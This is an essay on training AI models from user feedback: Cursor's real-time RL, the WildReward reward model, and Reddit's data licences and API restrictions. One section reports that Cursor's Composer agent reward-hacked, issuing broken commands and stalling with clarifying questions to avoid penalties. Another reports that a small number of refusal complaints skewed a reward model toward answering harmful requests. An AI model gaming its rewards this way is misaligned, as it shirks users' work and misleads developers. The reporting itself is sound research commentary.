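Cursor wanted its model to make fewer bad suggestions, which meant sometimes making none. Suppose a suggestion should appear only if it has at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The company can then give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

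0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, so the model does better by showing it. At 10%, the expected reward is −0.15, so it does better by showing nothing. The real formula also accounts for the suggestion's length and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

GitHub Copilot, a rival tool, apparently handled the same problem in 2022 with a separate small model that blocked suggestions scoring below 15%. Cursor instead changes the model that makes the suggestions. That model's output varies somewhat at random, and training makes outputs that earned a high reward more likely and those that earned a low one less likely. The reward comes from the programmer's response, so Cursor does not need a reward model. The calculation assumes, however, that the suggestions came from the version now in training, so after each update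 Cursor releases the new version to users and collects fresh responses. Each cycle takes one and a half to two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The total number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The main improvement was that programmers saw fewer unwanted suggestions.

#### From single edits to a coding agent

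Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that carries out larger programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they could release an improved version as often as every five hours. In live tests, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.3%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.1%. GitHub uses a slower process for Copilot's edit suggestions, training dozens of candidate models a month and running offline, internal and live tests on them.

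Composer also learned to exploit loopholes in its training. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so when the agent was likely to fail a task, it could avoid a penalty by issuing a broken command. Cursor fixed this by counting such commands as failures. Another, less obvious loophole was that the agent received no penalty for code it did not write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. If this had not been corrected, the agent would have made sharply fewer edits.

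Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when real users are trying to finish real work. That is plausible for the broken commands, but a clarifying question looks reasonable to the person who receives it. Cursor discovered that second loophole by monitoring how often the agent made edits.

#### The purchase by SpaceX

SpaceX, which owns the Grok developer xAI, has since bought Cursor. According to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*, the purchase took effect on 14 August 2026. Cursor says the two companies had been working together on model training since April. A footnote in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) states that the model received additional training on "anonymized Cursor workflow data", without specifying whether this included accepted and rejected suggestions. (SpaceXAI is xAI's trading name.)

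Two weeks after SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would withdraw its models from the editor on 12 November, saying it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It later extended the deadline without naming a new date, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). The editor was renamed Grok Build on 30 November, according to Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

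Buying an AI product gives a developer a continuing supply of user reactions, whereas a data licence can expire. Grok Build also offers models from Anthropic and Google, so its owner may be able to see how programmers respond to competitors' models. Its contracts with those competitors and with its users determine how it may use the responses.

### Feedback extracted from public chat logs

Developers without a popular product can look for reactions in chats that others have made public. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used WildChat, a large public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. WildChat has no thumbs or hearts, so the team looked for reactions in users' next messages. In a sample of 10,000 of these messages, 82% expressed no opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

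A language model sorted the follow-ups into five categories: rejecting the answer, correcting an error, neutral, engaging with the answer, and expressing satisfaction. When in doubt, it chose neutral. The team then relabelled about 12,000 neutral examples as positive, assuming that an answer was good if the user had praised another one on the same topic within two turns. In a check of 20 such cases, 90% supported this assumption. The team also corrected the labels on 572 complaints about refusals it considered justified and discarded the remaining neutral messages, which left 186,000 labelled answers.

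The reward model learned to score answers from 1 (rejection) to 4 (satisfaction). It estimates the probabilities that an answer belongs above levels 1, 2 and 3, and adds them to 1. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the answer scores 2.7. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, this number has the same meaning for every prompt, so a developer could set a minimum score for acceptable answers.

Engagement is a doubtful measure of approval. A user may ask a follow-up question out of interest or because the answer left something out. Meta's hearts suggest nearly the opposite preference from engagement, since users tended to give them to messages that ended the conversation. A developer's choice of signal can therefore determine whether an assistant learns to prolong conversations or end them.

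The larger of the two WildReward models, with 8 billion parameters, did well on tests of accuracy. It scored 69.7% on the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more appealing style, against 62.8% for the best of eight existing reward models. It did worse than the best of them at predicting people's choices on PPE-Human (62.5% against 64.6%) and on RewardBench (86.0% against 95.1%). WorldPM, which was trained on forum votes, was also better at spotting errors than at predicting taste.

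Reward models were also consistently better when a dataset of the same size came from ten times as many users.

Peng and colleagues used the 186,000 labels indirectly to improve the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 assistant. For each prompt, the current version of the assistant wrote eight answers, and the reward model picked the best and worst as a preference pair. The assistant's average score over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 with pairs picked by ArmoRM. When the assistant instead wrote its answers before training began, four per prompt, the average reached only 58.6.

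### Manipulation by users

Users can try to influence what a model learns by rewarding answers that favour a product or political cause, or by marking down every refusal in the hope of a more permissive model. Low reaction rates make this easier. In Meta's live test, the version without the heart signal received about 1,000 hearts per million prompts, so the next version's 9.7% gain was about 97 more hearts per million. A few dozen people could add that many in an afternoon. Random assignment gives some protection in such a test, because false hearts would be spread across all versions unless the group could tell them apart, but training data collected from ordinary use lacks this protection.

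A small share of unjustified complaints about refusals can damage a reward model. Peng and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter reward model without correcting the 572 such complaints in its data, about 0.3% of the total, and it learned to favour answering almost regardless of the request. Its accuracy at preferring a refusal to a harmful answer fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. On harmless requests, its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to a refusal rose from 72.0% to 97.0%.

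These users may not have been acting together, and an organised group might do more or less harm. The refusal score was also unstable, falling to 68.3% when the team left out the 12,000 recovered positive examples, which have no obvious connection with refusals. Still, a few hundred labels can matter when they all concern the same narrow behaviour and little else in the data contradicts them.

Han and colleagues found the same bias at Meta, where the heart model sometimes penalised justified refusals. Filtering the training data helped only slightly, so they kept hostile reactions in the data and relied on the separate safety model to counteract them. Limiting the weight of very active accounts would also make it harder for a small group to dominate, and the WildReward results suggest that spreading the data over more people improves the reward model.

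### Judging the current model

Unlike forum votes, reactions collected inside a chatbot product can directly show whether users dislike the chatbot's needless refusals, invented references or habit of saying goodbye, because they apply to the developer's own model, often the version currently in training. This helps in RLHF because, as Lambert explains, models differ in their writing habits.

How recent the reactions must be depends on the method. Cursor trains directly on responses to its latest version, so it needs new ones after every update. A reward model trained on reactions can stay useful across several versions. Meta's model for predicting heart reactions was tested on ten versions of the assistant, and its predictions of changes in how often users gave hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes. WildReward improved Llama using chat logs in which people had reacted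 to other models. The training required new answers from Llama but no new human reactions. Developers can therefore use reactions to other models, although having reactions to their own is an advantage.

User feedback is probably most useful for errors that the model cannot find by itself. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in answers and asked a model to choose between a corrected version and one that was still wrong. The model chose correctly 88% of the time for errors it could fix unaided, but 72% of the time for errors it could fix only with simulated user feedback. A developer that relies on a model to check its own work will therefore tend to miss the errors the model could not fix, and a user's complaint can reveal them.

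## What a data licence sells and what it costs

A developer without a popular product of its own can pay a platform for what the platform's users have written and voted on. Reddit is the best-documented seller because it began selling shares to the public in 2024 and must publish its accounts. 404 Media reported that the licences Reddit signed in January 2024 would pay it $203 million over two to three years. Google, the largest known buyer, reportedly pays $60 million a year. If Google's licence is part of the $203 million, it accounts for $120 million to $180 million, depending on its length, leaving $23 million to $83 million from all the other buyers.

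### The terms of Google's licence

Neither Google nor Reddit has published their contract. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from press reports and two announcements, Google's *An expanded partnership with Reddit* and a similar one by Reddit.

| Term | What is known |
|---|---|
| Data covered | Public posts, comments "etc.", and unspecified "enhanced signals" |
| Delivery | Continuous, through Reddit's Data API |
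| Permitted uses | Training, display and other uses in Google's products |
| Length | Undisclosed, though Reddit's early licences run for two to three years |
| Price | Reportedly $60 million a year |
| Exclusivity | Not exclusive for training, since OpenAI also has a licence |
| Deleted posts | Google's announcement does not mention them |

#### Delivery

A developer could train a model on a single copy of Reddit's archive, and for most purposes a copy from last year would be nearly as good as a new one. But a search engine needs a continuous feed to answer questions about a phone released last week. Google emphasised this in its announcement, describing the data as "real-time" and "structured". Structured data is already separated into parts such as title, author, text and score, so Google does not have to extract them from a web page's layout.

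A continuous feed also shows roughly when votes were cast. A licensee that requests the scores at noon and again in the evening can subtract the earlier scores from the later ones and compare two replies over the afternoon alone. Frequent requests can therefore replace part of the reaction log, even if Reddit never shares it. The licensee would still not know who voted, and small differences would be unreliable because Reddit blurs its scores.

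Anyone with API access can do the same on a small scale. According to PhoneArena's *Google and Reddit announce partnership to improve content discoverability across both services*, the deal did not change Reddit's general API rules, which require commercial users to get Reddit's approval and allow limited non-commercial use for free.

#### Permitted uses

Training and display affect Reddit differently. A model trained on a thread about dense bread may learn its advice without showing anyone the thread. Display puts the thread's text in front of a person searching for help, who may then click through to Reddit or may need nothing beyond what Google has shown. Google's announcement said the partnership would make it easier for people to take part in Reddit's communities. The two companies later fell out over whether Google's products were doing the opposite.

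Google also said the deal did not change its use of public pages that its software could crawl, including for training. Google therefore had another source of Reddit text, and was paying for faster and tidier access, the extra signals, and perhaps a lower risk of a dispute with Reddit.

The reported price may not be the net price, either. In the same announcement, Google said Reddit would improve its search using Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for building AI products. Reddit presumably pays for that service, so some of the money may go back to Google.

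#### Exclusivity

OpenAI signed its own licence with Reddit in May 2024 for an undisclosed price. In February, Robison (2024) had noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, held 8.7% of Reddit, a stake potentially worth about $435 million.

StockStory's *Why Reddit (RDDT) Stock Is Trading Lower Today* (2026) argues that Google has another reason to pay, to keep Reddit's data away from competitors. The existing licence has not kept the data from OpenAI, probably the most important competitor. An exclusive licence would have to cost much more, because Reddit would give up its income from every other buyer.

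In July 2024, Willison linked to a report that Google was the only search engine that still worked on Reddit. Reddit's robots.txt, the file that lists a website's rules for crawlers, asked all of them to stay away, but a Google testing tool appeared to receive a different version. Willison thought the licence was the likely reason, though neither company had confirmed it. Google may therefore have had a practical monopoly on searching Reddit, whether or not the contract promised one.

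#### Deleted posts

A licence can require the buyer to remove a post when its author deletes it. A buyer with a continuous feed can do this fairly easily for display, by checking that the post still exists before showing it. Training is harder to reverse. If the deleted post was the preferred answer in a preference pair, the developer can drop the pair from its dataset, but a reward model already trained on that pair stays the same until the next training run. The same applies when a reader changes a vote.

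Users are not parties to these contracts and have no say in their terms, but Reddit's sale of users' posts to AI developers led to an inquiry by the US consumer regulator.

### Whether the licence includes votes

Neither Google nor Reddit mentioned votes when describing the data, but Google almost certainly receives public scores. Reddit's API already supplies them to ordinary users, and a customer paying $60 million a year is unlikely to get less data than they do.

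There is no public evidence that any licensee receives the reaction log, and Reddit's promise never to license non-public content makes it less likely. The "enhanced signals" could be something in between, such as exact scores instead of blurred ones, hourly vote totals, or a warning that a thread had attracted automated votes, none of which would identify anyone. Exact scores would cost Reddit almost nothing to supply and would be useful to Google. This is a guess, and the signals may have nothing to do with votes. Search Engine Journal took the phrase to mean information that would help Google display Reddit content in more useful ways. Google's own wording covers both display and training, so it is consistent with using the signals to choose which threads to show in search or to build a reward model.

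### What licences earn

Reddit reports licence income as part of "other revenue". PPC Land describes this category as mainly data licensing, but it also includes Reddit Premium, a paid subscription, so the figures below are upper limits on licence income.

In the second quarter of 2026, Reddit's other revenue was $43 million out of a total of $805 million, or 5.3%. Reddit had 130 million daily users, so this came to about 33 cents per daily user for the quarter. *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026) reports that other revenue rose to $48 million out of $895 million in the third quarter. That is 5.4% of the total, or 37 cents per daily user. Advertising brought in $6.50 per daily user in the same quarter, nearly 18 times as much.

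Google's reported fee is $15 million a quarter, roughly a third of the revenue Reddit classes as "other". That is $60 million a year, slightly less than 2% of the $3.09 billion Reddit took in over the year to September 2026.

At the end of 2025, Reddit reported that it had yet to earn $143.7 million from long-term contracts, most of which are content licences. The licences it signed in January 2024 would account for only about $68 million of that, even if they all ran for three years and paid in equal instalments. Most of the remainder probably comes from later licences, including OpenAI's. At the third quarter's rate, other revenue would pass $143.7 million in about nine months, so Reddit needs renewals or new buyers to keep its licence income at the present level.

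Other revenue has nevertheless been growing faster. It rose by 7% year on year in the third quarter of 2025 and 8% in the fourth, then by 24% and 35% in the second and third quarters of 2026. Reddit had not announced a major new licence that would explain this. It may have signed smaller ones without announcing them, or its existing contracts may have rising fees. Subscriptions could also have contributed.

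### The dispute over renewal

By September 2025 Reddit was in early talks with Google about a successor to the 2024 licence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Reddit in Talks to Strike Next AI Content Pact With Google* (2025). Reddit wanted closer integration with Google's AI products and wanted Google to encourage people who arrived from a search to contribute actively to Reddit's forums.

The talks also covered dynamic pricing, in which the fee would depend on how much Reddit's content contributed to AI answers. Under a flat fee, Google pays the same whether its products draw on Reddit a million or a billion times a year. If Google instead paid a tenth of a cent for each answer that cited a Reddit thread, it would owe $60 million after 60 billion answers.

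Such a formula would reward Reddit for text that appears in answers, because citations are easy to count. It would be far harder to apply to votes used in training, because nobody can tell from an assistant's answer how much the votes on a baking forum influenced it. Reddit would have to charge for that use in some other way, such as a fixed fee for each training run.

On 22 July 2026, StockStory relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Reddit's executives were reconsidering the Google licence. The headline of International Business Times' *Reddit Is Reportedly Not Renewing an AI Deal With Google* (2026) is more definite than the article's text, which also describes Reddit as reconsidering. Reddit's complaint concerned AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results. If a summary of a Reddit thread answers a user's question, fewer people visit Reddit and it loses advertising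 income. Google responded that its AI features help publishers reach larger audiences.

A week later, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said that "people don't want a summary of reddit, they want reddit" (Bell, 2026, *Reddit's CEO sure seems frustrated with Google's AI overviews*). Reddit published its quarterly results the same day without announcing any new licences. Huffman called data licensing "an expanding marketplace" that extended beyond Google and OpenAI, but declined to comment on the status of new agreements.

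Reddit's shares fell 21% the next day, their largest one-day fall since the company went public. The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) attributes the fall to the lack of new licences, but that can explain only part of it. With about 206 million shares, Reddit lost roughly $7.7 billion in market value, equal to 128 years of Google's reported fee. Some investors had hoped for much larger licences, but analysts also worried about Reddit's growth in the United States and its dependence on visitors from Google.

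#### Who needs the deal more

Visitors from search matter more to Reddit than the licence fee does. Rijo reports that search referrals fell "meaningfully" in the third quarter and that Reddit warned its daily users could drop by a low-double-digit percentage in the fourth. A 10% drop would mean 13 million fewer daily users. Income would probably fall by a smaller percentage, because people who log in and use the app bring in more than 80% of what Reddit earns from its audience.

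This makes it less risky for Reddit to close its pages to casual visitors. According to Vargas (2026), in *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google*, Reddit planned to begin testing a login-only mode in the last quarter of 2026, partly to stop AI companies from scraping its content. A login requirement for the whole site would strengthen Reddit's position in the negotiations, since Google could no longer crawl public pages instead if the licence lapsed, but it would also reduce Reddit's search traffic even further.

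Reddit has changed its demands accordingly. Its chief operating officer, Jen Wong, said the company wanted to get as much value as possible from new deals. Besides fees, executives want chatbots to name Reddit as the source when they use its data, and to send people to the site.

### Whether buyers pay for human judgement

Reddit promotes its data as a record of human taste. Euronews' *'The taste layer of the internet'* (2026), an interview with Wong about why AI needs people, takes its title from that idea. If the idea is right, votes should be among the most valuable data Reddit sells, because they record what people thought of each reply.

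The published evidence gives this only limited support. Reddit votes did worse than Stack Exchange votes in Wang and colleagues' comparison, so a developer that wants only votes has good reason to look elsewhere first. But a licensee with a continuous feed could correct for a comment's age and might get better results.

Paid annotators are another alternative. Lambert puts a smaller vendor contract at about $500,000, so Google's reported fee of $60 million a year would pay for about 120 of them. Forum votes add little once a developer has plenty of paid comparisons, so Google seems unlikely to be paying that much mainly for votes.

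The fee looks more like a payment for text and search than for votes. In its announcement, Google emphasised fresh content and better displays. Google and Reddit have since been arguing about summaries and visitors, and Reddit's ideas for a new deal concern how its content appears in AI products. None of the reports describes a disagreement over votes.

But text and judgement are hard to separate on Reddit, and votes probably do add to the price of a licence, mainly because they sort the text. A popular question may attract hundreds of replies, many of them wrong, rude or jokes, and the votes help Google find the few worth showing. Social Media Today makes the same point about product recommendations, where upvotes and downvotes bring the most relevant discussions to the top. Without scores, the archive would be worth less to a search engine, even if no developer trained a reward model on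 it.

Reddit's income from its largest customers is a poor guide to what its votes are worth for alignment. Google and OpenAI have their own users' reactions, so they need Reddit's votes less than most AI developers do. A small developer would gain more from the votes but is unlikely to have $60 million a year to spend on a licence.

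## How platforms restrict access to votes and reactions

Developers could once collect Reddit's posts and scores for free without a licence. Since 2023 Reddit has blocked most ways of doing this, and other platforms have taken similar steps. Few of these measures target votes in particular, but a score usually comes attached to a post, so a developer who loses access to the posts loses the scores too.

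### API keys and prices

Software that uses an API identifies itself with a key, a code the platform issues. The platform can count each key's requests, charge for them, or cancel the key.

#### Reddit's charges in 2023

Reddit announced in April 2023 that it would charge for some uses of its API. Fortune (2023) reported that Reddit's CEO, Steve Huffman, promised to keep access free for researchers and for developers of tools that improve the site, such as moderation bots. One app developer said Reddit's staff justified the change by citing server costs and what Reddit lost when people didn't use its official app.

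Third-party Reddit apps were affected most. Apollo's developer, Christian Selig, said Reddit wanted $12,000 for every 50 million requests. Apollo made about 7 billion requests a month, so it would have owed about $20 million a year. In June, Fortune (2023) reported that Apollo and a similar app, Reddit Is Fun, were due to close and that many forums had protested.

An AI developer needs far fewer requests than a popular app, which fetches the same posts again for each reader. One request can return up to 100 posts or comments. Fischer (2026) reports in *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* that Reddit has more than 27 billion posts and comments. Copying each one once would take about 270 million requests and cost roughly $65,000 at the rate Reddit quoted to Apollo. The price alone would not have stopped many AI companies, but they also needed permission to train on the data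 and a way to find old posts.

#### The loss of Pushshift

Reddit's API was a poor way to find old posts. *PETLP* (2025) shows that in June 2023 it returned few posts more than about six months old from 18 forums on current affairs. The paper infers that Reddit imposed a rolling six-month window. Another possible cause is that the API lists only about 1,000 posts at a time for any forum, which doesn't go back far on a busy one.

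Researchers avoided this problem by using Pushshift, an independent archive of Reddit posts and comments that anyone could search or download until 2023. EleutherAI used Pushshift's files to build OpenWebText2. The records included scores, but Pushshift often saved a post before most of the votes had come in.

Reddit cut off Pushshift's API access in May 2023, saying Pushshift had broken the API's terms, and later let it return only as a tool for approved moderators. Copies of Pushshift's older files still circulate, but they contain no recent votes.

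#### The closure of the public API

Reddit later stopped developers from creating their own API keys. According to Postpone, a service for scheduling posts, every app now needs Reddit's explicit approval. In August 2026 Reddit still said it would "continue to support limited public API access", but on 30 September it announced that this access would end in March 2027 (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027*).

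| Date | Change | Who keeps access |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2026 | Reddit stops accepting new requests for public API access | Existing apps |
| 13 November 2026 | RSS feeds end | Moderators can get alerts through another app |
| 12 January 2027 | Reddit starts removing apps and users that have not registered or replied to it | Registered apps |
| March 2027 | Public API access ends | Partners with written agreements |

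By December 2026, the first two dates had passed. Apps that already had access could expect to keep it until at least 12 January.

Developers can now get access to Reddit's data by paying or by moving their apps to Reddit's Developer Platform, although Hutchinson (2026), in *Reddit ends support for RSS feeds*, describes access as paid-only. Apps on the platform run on Reddit's servers, which suits a moderation bot but not a team that wants to download scores in bulk. More than 14,000 apps and bots have registered to move, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping*. Reddit is offering $1,000 for each eligible app that completes the move, but its $1 million fund can pay for only 1,000 apps.

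Some commercial customers keep a more direct connection. Meltwater (2026), a media-monitoring company, announced in February that it had become an official partner and would continue to use Reddit's enterprise APIs. But paying customers can also lose data. Brandwatch (2026), which sells a similar service, told its users that Reddit posts would arrive with a delay and that they would have access to only 13 months of history.

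#### X's prices

Twitter, now X, used to offer researchers a free API with few restrictions. It announced the end of free access in February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company. *Post-Post-API Age* (Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues, 2025) lists prices of $100 a month for 10,000 posts and $5,000 a month for a million. Enterprise plans cost $42,000 to $210,000 a month, according to Nieman Lab.

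At $5,000 per million, each post costs half a cent. That is about 2,000 times what a developer who fetches 100 posts per request would pay per post at Reddit's 2023 rate. A collection of 10 million posts would cost $50,000 and take ten months. A large AI company could easily afford this, but most university research groups could not.

### Bans on training in developer terms

A platform can also give developers data but forbid them to train models on it. Reddit's 2023 API terms require developers to get permission from the rights holders before training on posts. In June 2025, X changed its developer agreement to forbid using its API or content to train a "foundation or frontier model". The ban does not affect xAI, which belongs to the same company as X and trains Grok on X's posts.

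Under such terms, a researcher can count the likes on a million posts and publish the results, but may breach the contract by training a reward model on the same likes. X's wording leaves some doubt about whether the restriction covers small reward models, since a model with a billion parameters is not at the frontier.

These bans are hard to enforce because a platform can rarely tell from a trained model whose votes influenced it. The platform can cancel the API key of a developer it suspects, but by then the developer already has a copy of the data. It can also sue, though how far courts will support platforms is still in dispute.

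### Crawler rules in robots.txt

Developers can collect pages directly from a website without an API key. The site can use its robots.txt file to ask all crawlers or particular ones to keep out, but the file can't stop a crawler that ignores it. To block such a crawler, the site has to take other measures, such as refusing connections from certain IP addresses.

Since mid-2024, Reddit's robots.txt file has apparently allowed Google's crawler and disallowed others. Reddit denied that this was because of Google's licence. It said that some search engines could not or would not make enforceable promises about how they used its content, including for AI. Under that explanation, search engines still need an agreement with Reddit to be let in.

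Reddit also decided to block the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that saves copies of web pages (Tsai, August 2025, linked in Tsai, 2026, *Reddit to Remove RSS*). Reddit said AI companies were scraping its pages from the archive instead of from Reddit. The saved pages had also provided a rough record of how scores changed, since each copy showed the score on the day it was saved.

*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 64.1% of the robots.txt files in its sample had only general rules for all crawlers. Among the files with rules for specific crawlers, OpenAI's GPTBot was the AI crawler named most often, at 19.9%.

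Rules for specific uses are less useful when one crawler collects data for several purposes. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that more than a third of classified crawler requests come from such mixed-use bots. A site that blocks one to avoid AI training may also disappear from a search engine. Reddit can negotiate its own terms with Google, but a small forum has to risk either AI training on its data or losing its place in search results.

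### The end of feeds and data dumps

An RSS feed lists a site's newest posts in a form that software can read, usually without a login. Reddit's feeds did not include scores, but a developer could still get some information about votes by requesting a forum's top posts for the month, which were listed in order of score.

*Reddit Blamed Scrapers for Killing RSS* (Downes, 2026) reported the shutdown of Reddit's RSS feeds, which was planned for 13 November. Reddit said RSS had become "a common surface for large-scale scraping and automated abuse". Moderators can have alerts sent to the messaging services Discord or Slack, but other readers get no replacement. The feed reader Feedly expects to keep showing Reddit posts because it gets them through the API.

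Jeff Johnson, a software developer quoted by Tsai, doubts Reddit's explanation. In June, Reddit had already limited how often software could request its feeds, and Johnson asks why it did not tighten that limit instead. A limit per address would do little against a scraper that spreads its requests over thousands of addresses, but ending RSS won't stop that scraper either, because it can also collect ordinary web pages.

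Stack Overflow, the programming site in the Stack Exchange network, restricted a much richer source of voting data. For years Stack Exchange had posted regular data dumps, complete copies of its public content, on the Internet Archive. The dumps record every vote and its date but do not identify who cast ordinary upvotes and downvotes. Developers can use the dates to correct for the extra time older answers have had to collect votes, which they cannot do with a single set of Reddit scores.

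In July 2024 Stack Overflow moved its data dumps to its own site. Users must now log in and agree not to use the files to train language models. Many contributors objected because they had published their answers under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse them, even commercially, if they give credit and share adaptations on the same terms. Volunteers have continued to upload copies elsewhere. Earlier in 2024, Stack Overflow had signed agreements with Google and OpenAI, so the two companies did not depend on the dumps.

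### Login walls

A login wall lets a platform link every page view to an account and slow down or ban accounts that read too much. Account holders have also accepted the terms of service, which may forbid scraping. A scraper can still create accounts, but it needs many and risks having them banned.

Reddit started restricting access with Old Reddit, the site's earlier design, which has simple pages that are easy to scrape. Old Reddit has required a login since July 2026, and Reddit plans to limit it further, to moderators and people who have used it in the previous six months.

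On 29 October 2026 Huffman announced that Reddit as a whole would become "a primarily logged-in experience". Rijo (2026) notes in *Reddit plans to make logins the norm* that 77.7 million of the 130.3 million daily visitors in the second quarter, or 60%, were not logged in. Reddit said it would begin tests outside the United States before the end of the year, but did not name the countries or announce a date for a general change.

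Fischer reports that visitors without an account will still be able to see Reddit's homepage and any post they reach through a search result or a shared link. Reddit has not decided what else they will be able to see. A scraper could use those links to reach individual posts and their scores, though working through a whole forum would be harder.

### Hidden likes and dislikes

A platform can leave a post public while hiding people's reactions to it. Reddit lets moderators hide the scores of new comments for up to a day, so that early votes have less influence on later ones. The scores then appear, so a developer collecting them for AI training loses very little.

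In November 2021 YouTube permanently stopped showing viewers how many people had disliked a video, and it removed the figure from its API the following month. The dislike button still works, and creators can see the count for their own videos. YouTube said it wanted to discourage organised dislike campaigns, which had become less common in its tests when the count was hidden.

Without public dislike counts, like counts are a weaker measure of quality. Suppose two repair videos each have 900 likes, but one has 50 dislikes and the other has 4,000 because the repair doesn't work. They now look equally popular to an outside developer. YouTube and its owner, Google, can still see the dislikes, and Google could use them in training.

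In June 2024 X hid the list of posts each user has liked. Anyone could previously see this list on a user's profile, but now only that user can. Authors can still see who liked their posts, and everyone can see the totals. X said the change would protect privacy, and Musk said people should be able to like posts without being attacked for it.

Hiding likes gave X's users more privacy from one another, which is a good reason to do it. But X still has the record of who liked what, and reactions linked to a person are the most valuable kind for training. The change therefore also gave X an advantage over other developers, whether or not it intended to.

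### The platforms' reasons and the critics' reply

Huffman gives four reasons for the login plan: a better experience for users, more advertising income, safety regulation and the protection of Reddit's data. He says that "the vast majority" of unauthorised access happens through pages that don't require a login, though he gives no figures. Reddit would also lose fewer visitors by closing these pages now that fewer people arrive from search.

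Critics think Reddit is restricting access mainly for money. Downes says scraping is "almost certainly not the real reason" for ending RSS, and points out that logged-in users bring in most of Reddit's income. Heer (2026), in *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down*, finds two of Reddit's three reasons in Fischer's report (user experience, advertising and scraping) believable. He adds that Reddit will not pay the users whose contributions it is protecting.

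As critics point out, Reddit is not withdrawing its data from AI companies and says it will go on selling licences. Huffman replies that a licence lets Reddit decide what buyers may do with the data and how they present it, whereas a scraper can do anything. Users may benefit from that control if Reddit makes buyers remove deleted posts. But Reddit chooses the conditions, and it also has a commercial reason to close the free channels, because a developer who can get the data for free has little reason to buy it.

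The platforms' stated reasons for restricting access are most convincing for narrow measures, such as X's private likes. They are less convincing for limits on Reddit's public API, because Reddit already approves each app and can cancel the key of anyone who misuses it.

### Effects on research and open datasets

The best evidence of the effect on research comes from X, formerly Twitter. *RIP Twitter API* (Murtfeldt, 2024) counted 33,306 studies that used Twitter data between 2006 and 2024, and found a 13% drop after the platform began charging for API access. The drop will probably grow, because many of the studies published in 2023 used data collected before the change.

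The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a group that defends research on technology companies, surveyed 167 researchers in 2023. CJR's *Q&A* (2023) reports that more than 100 projects had been cancelled, halted or moved to other platforms. Researchers affected by the change were probably more likely to respond, so the survey can't show what share of all projects were affected. Botometer, a tool for detecting automated accounts on Twitter, was one of the affected projects. Such a tool would help a developer remove fake likes from training data.

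Dang reports that 104 of the 167 researchers also mentioned possible legal action as a concern. Twitter had threatened to sue researchers who did not delete their existing datasets, according to *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025). Deleting a dataset prevents other people from checking the studies based on it.

Reddit was by far the most popular alternative among researchers who planned to leave X, but it has since restricted access too. In August 2024, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to Reddit about its API changes and asked it to improve access for American researchers.

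#### What academics keep

Reddit's main offer to academics is Reddit for Researchers, a programme for non-commercial work that it is building with OpenMined, which develops privacy tools. OpenMined's *Reddit for Researchers Beta Program is Growing!* says that "dozens of researchers" have joined. That is far fewer than the thousands who once used free data. It is unclear whether members can download individual scores, or whether the programme will change when the public API closes in March 2027.

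Some universities have their own archives. AusReddit, at Queensland University of Technology, has more than 131 million comments from 593 forums related to Australia (Fleet, *Exploring AusReddit*). Other researchers can search its aggregate data up to January 2025. Aggregates are useful for studying how language changes, but training a reward model requires the text and score of each reply.

Official research access can also leave out much of what users see. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) used test accounts to collect an Instagram feed and applied limits like those that Meta, Instagram's owner, has set for researchers. A minimum of 25,000 followers per account would have excluded about half of the posts. A reward model trained on the rest would learn mainly from reactions to posts from popular accounts.

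#### Open training data

The main evidence for open datasets is *Consent in Crisis* (2024), which audited the websites behind several public collections of training text. It recorded what their robots.txt files and terms of service allowed AI companies and web archives to do. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of text covered by robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers rose from almost nothing to more than 5%, and it passed 25% for the most actively maintained sites. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4, a widely used collection, and often contradicted the same site's robots.txt file.

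These figures measure what websites forbid, which may differ from what developers lose. Crawlers can ignore the rules, and text already collected does not disappear. *Web Crawler Restrictions* cites research showing that crawlers run by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl (a non-profit that supplies much of the text in open collections) did follow robots.txt. Reddit disputes this about Anthropic, which it has sued over scraping.

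Nobody has separately measured the effect of platform restrictions on open preference data. The Stanford dataset and others like it remain available, but researchers outside Reddit will find it much harder to build a successor from recent votes. The loss is probably smaller for Stack Exchange, because volunteers still copy its dumps.

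## What users agree to and what they can refuse

Platforms get their own right to use reactions mainly from the terms of service and privacy policies users accept. These documents set out in detail who owns a post and what the company may do with it, but they are much less clear about votes.

### How the terms classify a vote

A vote could count as content, which the user licenses to the company, or as usage data, which the company collects under its privacy policy. Some AI products have a separate category for feedback, which the company may use as it likes.

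Reddit's users keep ownership of what they post and grant Reddit a broad licence that includes AI training. The user agreement describes content as material such as text, links and images, so the licence covers a written reply. Votes appear instead in the privacy policy, among the actions that Reddit records when someone uses the site.

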